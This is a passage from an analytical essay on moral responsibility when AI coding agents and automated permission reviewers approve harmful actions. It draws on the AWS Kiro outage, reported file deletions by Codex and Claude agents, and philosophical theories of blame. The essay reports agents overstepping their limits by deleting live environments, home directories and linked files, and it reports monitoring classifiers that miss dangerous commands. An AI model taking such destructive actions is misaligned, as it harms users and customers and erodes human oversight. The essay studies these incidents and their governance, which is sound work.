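There is no evidence that an automated reviewer approved Kiro's action. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, but doesn't say in its statement whether the engineer approved the deletion, approved something broader or had turned the requests off. The outage therefore can't show whether people should answer for a reviewer's approvals, but it can illustrate how the main theories of responsibility apply when an agent causes damage using means that people gave it.

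### Looking for a reviewer's mistake

A harmful action that Auto-review or auto mode had approved would be a better test, but there seems to be no well-documented case. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described an investigation into reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sottiaux says the deletions most commonly happened when people ran Codex with full access and without Auto-review, so most of them were not a reviewer's mistake. The model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and then deleted the real one by mistake.

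The evidence on auto mode is weaker. *Opus 4.7 Data Loss Crisis*, from yurukusa's (2026) tracker of Claude Code bugs, cites a user's complaint that the classifier allowed dangerous operations, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. The CyberSec Guru describes the opposite failure, in which an agent noticed that files were vanishing and tried to stop the deletion, but the classifier blocked it twice. This story is also unconfirmed. If it is true, the own-approval principle doesn't cover it, because the principle applies only to approvals and here the classifier made things worse by denying an action.

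Automated reviewers have published miss rates of around 10%, so they have very probably approved something harmful by now. But a user who has just lost her files may not know whether a reviewer saw the command, and if she does know, she has little reason to publish the log.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for blame. The person must have had some control over what happened, and she must have known what she was doing or been in a position to know. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance, but not if they had caused their own ignorance. He cited laws that doubled the penalty for a drunken offender, who could have chosen not to get drunk.

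A developer who never sees her agent's command doesn't know that it is about to delete six branches. Whether that excuses her depends partly on why she doesn't know. If she turned on the reviewer so that she wouldn't have to look, her ignorance is partly her own doing, though she may have had good reasons for turning it on.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a learning machine causes harm, there can be nobody who meets the conditions for responsibility. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer determines how it behaves and the operator can predict this from the manual. If it causes harm, either the manufacturer built it badly or the operator misused it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns from its passengers' movements and one day leaves an executive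 waiting upstairs so long that he misses a business appointment. No programmer wrote an instruction to strand him, and the building's owner couldn't have known it would happen.

Matthias concluded that people must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which no person is responsible for some harms. Unlike the elevator in his example, today's coding agents do most of their learning before release. But their behaviour still comes from training rather than written rules, so their makers and users have much the same difficulty predicting it.

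One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Someone can foresee that an agent with the power to delete production systems will eventually delete one, even though nobody could have predicted that Kiro would delete that environment on that day. A narrower role would have prevented the outage without anyone having to predict Kiro's behaviour, and a second person checking the plan might have too. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", there probably shouldn't have been so much access without peer review.

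The outage is probably not an example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because people at Amazon had enough control and knowledge to prevent it, although it isn't clear which people.

The gap is more plausible when an agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. A developer who wants an agent to remove old branches has to let it delete branches. Suppose she protects the release branches, writes down the exceptions she knows about and names the six branches to delete, but the agent adds a seventh, which holds a colleague's unfinished work, and the reviewer misses it. She knew that mistakes were possible but couldn't have foreseen this one. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* quotes Anthropic's warning that its classifier "may still allow some risky actions".

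She took a reasonable risk and it turned out badly. Unless the supplier was careless, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the lost branch. That is a responsibility gap, but it's less disturbing than the name suggests, because careful people cause accidents all the time, as when a driver skids on ice that nobody could see. The colleague mostly needs his work back and an account of what happened, and he can be owed both even if nobody was at fault.

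### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what kind of control would keep people responsible for machines that act by themselves. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control but few could say what that meant. The paper gives two conditions for such control.

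Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may have no idea what the button does. Conversely, people may control a system that acts without their prior approval, provided it reliably does what they have reason to want and somebody understands it. The theory is therefore more compatible with automated reviewers than one might expect from the phrase "human in the loop".

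If the Financial Times's account is right, Kiro failed the tracking condition because it responded to the wish to fix the problem but not to the obvious wish, shared by everyone at AWS, to keep the service available to customers in the meantime. Deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a sensible repair for a test system that nobody is using, but on a live service it conflicts with that second wish.

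Tracing is harder to judge from outside. "Broader permissions than expected" suggests that somebody didn't know what the role allowed. If that was the engineer, he or she may have understood Kiro but not how much it could destroy. Whoever configured the role presumably knew what it allowed but may not have expected an agent to use it. In that case, neither of them would have understood both the agent and its access, and tracing requires at least one person who does.

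Peer review can help if the second person has that understanding. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a "peer", or whether the new rule covers production access for an agent. Those details matter because a colleague who approves a role without knowing that Kiro will use it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

An automated reviewer would help mainly with tracking, since it compares a command with what the user asked for. Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's published rules, it should have treated a plan to delete a live environment as suspicious. But it can't respond to reasons that nobody has written down, such as the customer's yearly update.

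Tracing requires a person who understood the arrangement. The reviewer does little to meet that requirement and may make it harder to meet, because the developer now has to understand how two models behave instead of one, and which actions skip the second. A log showing which model approved the command isn't enough. If the developer treats the approvals as her own, her colleagues have someone to hold responsible, but she doesn't understand the arrangement any better.

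### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people working with automated systems can serve a similar purpose, but they protect the technology. When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if she had little control over what it did.

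One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, put the plane into a stall. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argued that focusing on those mistakes drew attention away from the automation, which had left them little practice for years and then handed them control at the worst moment.

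Amazon's phrase "user error" has some of this effect. It suggests that one person was responsible, but the engineer who uses a role isn't necessarily the person who set its permissions. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to blame the user rather than the product. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* frames the dispute similarly.

Elish's description doesn't fit perfectly, however. The engineer had a lot of power over the system, perhaps more than he or she knew, whereas the operators Elish describes typically have little. Amazon's statement doesn't name the engineer, and the company responded by changing its own rules. The Decoder thinks those changes are hard to reconcile with the claim that users were simply at fault. A company can reasonably respond to a user's error by making it harder to repeat. But if a rule that Amazon could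 have made in November would have prevented an outage in December, Amazon had control over the outage too.

Amazon came closer to saying this in March 2026, when it told reporters that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have", according to Fortune (2026). The statement was about separate problems on its shopping site. It allows for two faults, one by the team and one in the systems that let the error spread, and would also have been a better description of the December outage.

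Amazon said that only one of those later incidents involved AI tools, and blamed it on "an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (company blog post, quoted in Fortune, 2026). The engineer was in the loop this time, but someone who takes advice from an agent can't easily tell that it came from an old page. Amazon's explanation also doesn't mention whoever should have updated the wiki.

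Outsiders also tend to blame the nearest human. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a Reddit post by a developer who had told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave his original files alone. The test folder contained 614 links to the originals. While clearing the folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Reddit's summary of the comments called the incident "a major skill issue", mainly because he had no remote backup.

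The commenters have a point about the backup, which would have made the deletion much less serious. But they also blamed him for the deletion itself, even though he had given the right instruction. The only source for the story is one post that has since disappeared, and it isn't clear whether a reviewer saw the command.

Using the own-approval principle to assign blame can create a moral crumple zone. The user would be blamed for every mistake the reviewer makes, regardless of what the user could have known or done. The supplier might then feel less pressure to improve the reviewer, because each failure would look like the customer's fault.

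But manual prompts can create one too. If a developer has answered 60 prompts that day and misses the one dangerous command, she has still formally approved it, and everyone can point to her click. Most of Anthropic's testers approved such a command. Handing the prompts to a model relieves her of a task that people do badly. If the principle is read as a rule about blame, she would still be blamed for that task after the model took it over.

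### The case for the principle

A defender can reply that most users have more control than Elish's operators, such as the pilot who can't redesign the autopilot. A developer can decide what her agent may access. On her own computer, she is often the only person who can do this sensibly, because the supplier doesn't know which of her code branches matter.

The user may also have chosen the reviewer, and she gains from it. Vorwerck describes how manual review becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. A user who lets five agents work through the afternoon benefits from not being asked to approve each action, so it seems fair that she should bear the consequences when one of those actions goes wrong.

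The argument about excuses is the most persuasive. Suppose users were responsible for what they approved themselves but not for what a reviewer approved. A developer who read every prompt would be blamed for an occasional mistake, while a colleague who turned on the reviewer and stopped looking would always have an excuse. People would learn to protect their careers by knowing as little as possible about what their agents do.

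These arguments justify holding users responsible for something, but not for as much as the principle claims. A user who chooses the reviewer is responsible for that choice, but if the reviewer catches far more than she would, the choice was good even if it misses one command. Gaining from the arrangement is a reason for her to pay for the damage, which isn't the same as deserving blame for it. And a team can still blame the careless colleague for giving an agent the right to delete release branches and never opening the log, whatever the reviewer did.

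The principle therefore isn't needed to blame careless users, and using it to assign blame is unfair to careful ones. It works better as a rule for deciding who has to put things right.

### Repair and explanation without blame

Bernard Williams, in *Moral Luck* (1981), described a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly try to console him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander did. He has a relation to the death that nobody else has, and it may move him to make amends that nobody could demand of a bystander.

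Losing a branch is much less serious, but the developer is in a similar position because her agent deleted it while doing her work. She owes it to her team to repair the damage and explain what happened, though she can do both without accepting that she did anything wrong.

Amazon owed its Cost Explorer customers a working service and an honest account of the outage, whoever was at fault. Amazon's Correction of Error procedure is for learning from incidents, even those that few customers noticed. An inquiry of this kind can find out why the role was so broad without first deciding whom to blame, and engineers are probably more forthcoming when it doesn't begin by assigning blame.

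The duty to explain is harder to meet when a model approved the command. The developer can explain how she set up the agent and what she asked for, but not necessarily why the reviewer allowed the command. Codex's reviewer gives a rationale she can pass on, but auto mode's classifier approves most actions with only a one-word verdict, and only the supplier can investigate why it approved a command. So the developer must explain her own choices to her team, and the supplier must explain the reviewer's mistakes to its users.

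Some philosophers think people can close a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener rejected this and argued for taking responsibility after the harm, in the sense of answering for it.

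The principle that users should treat an automated reviewer's approvals as their own resembles the proposal by Champagne and Tonkens. But the person who volunteers to take responsibility in their proposal has rank and a real choice, and many people who work with an automated reviewer have neither. Kiener's version suits them better, since a developer can answer for a particular deletion once she knows what was deleted.

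### Three users

The case for users treating an automated reviewer's approvals as their own depends on facts about the user. Those facts differ depending on whether the user chose the reviewer, a supplier switched them to it, or their employer requires it.

| | Chose the reviewer | Moved to it by default | Employer imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she choose the arrangement? | Yes | No, but she can change it | No |
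| Who gains? | She does | She does, mostly | Mainly her employer |
| Can she limit the agent's access? | Usually | Usually | Only as far as her employer lets her |
| Does she know that the reviewer makes mistakes? | She should | Perhaps not | It depends on her training |

A developer who reads about Auto-review and turns it on meets the traditional conditions for blame for her own setup, because she controls the agent's access and knows that some dangerous commands will get through. Matthias's responsibility gap can then arise only when a mistake happens despite reasonable precautions. She can also be the person whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires, if she has learned what the reviewer sees and what it misses. Elish's worry is weakest here. If this developer left the release branches unprotected, her team can fairly blame her.

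But her understanding can go out of date when the supplier changes the models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched him to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran the test that destroyed 700 GB of his data and a week's work. Guillemot may share some of the fault, because when Fable had earlier suggested a check for agents that were still running, he complained that the code was far too complicated. But he hadn't picked the model that ran the test. It isn't clear that a reviewer approved anything here either.

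**A user moved to automated review by default** has nearly as much control as one who chose it. In the terminal version of Claude Code, she can switch permission modes with Shift+Tab. But this helps only if she knows about the change. The day after it, she may not know that a model has started answering permission prompts for her, and it would be unfair to blame her for relying on it.

Her excuse gets weaker with time. Someone who used to answer dozens of prompts a day should notice when they stop, and after a few weeks she can hardly claim she never wondered why. A person who started using Claude Code after August never saw the prompts, so she wouldn't notice their absence. The more experienced user may therefore be more to blame for the same lapse.

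Tracing also fails until she understands the new arrangement. The people at Anthropic who chose the default did understand it. They are answerable for that choice even if it was a good one, and blaming users for the classifier's misses would make them a crumple zone for Anthropic's decision. She should still restore the branch and tell her team, since it was her task.

If the developer's company requires auto mode, writes the rules and gives her agent more access than it needs, most of the case for the principle disappears. She didn't choose the reviewer, the extra output goes mainly to the company, and she can't narrow the access if an administrator controls it. There is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the people who made these decisions could have decided otherwise. If the company still requires her to treat every approval as her own, her position is almost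 exactly the one Elish described, in which a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

Pressure to use the tools makes this worse. AWS had reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*). James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that at clients other than AWS, developers under strain to deliver faster "end up giving the AI a bit too much latitude". TechTarget also cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Only 48% said that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% didn't trust it to work correctly. When so many developers don't always check code they distrust, the way companies organise the work is probably part of the cause.

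The AWS engineer resembles this employee in some ways. The employer had built the agent, encouraged its use and controlled the permissions. But nobody has shown that AWS made the engineer use Kiro for that job, or that the engineer couldn't have asked for a narrower role. If the engineer knew how broad the role was and let Kiro work unsupervised anyway, the engineer deserves some of the blame. If the engineer didn't know, more of it belongs to whoever was supposed to check.

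An employee should still word her requests clearly, report access that looks too broad and say honestly what she did and didn't see. If she notices that the agent can delete release branches and keeps quiet, she deserves some blame if it deletes one. But the company chose the reviewer and can change its settings, so it should treat the approvals as its own. That means naming a manager who has the authority to narrow the agent's access or turn the reviewer off, and who must answer to any customer whose branch is deleted.
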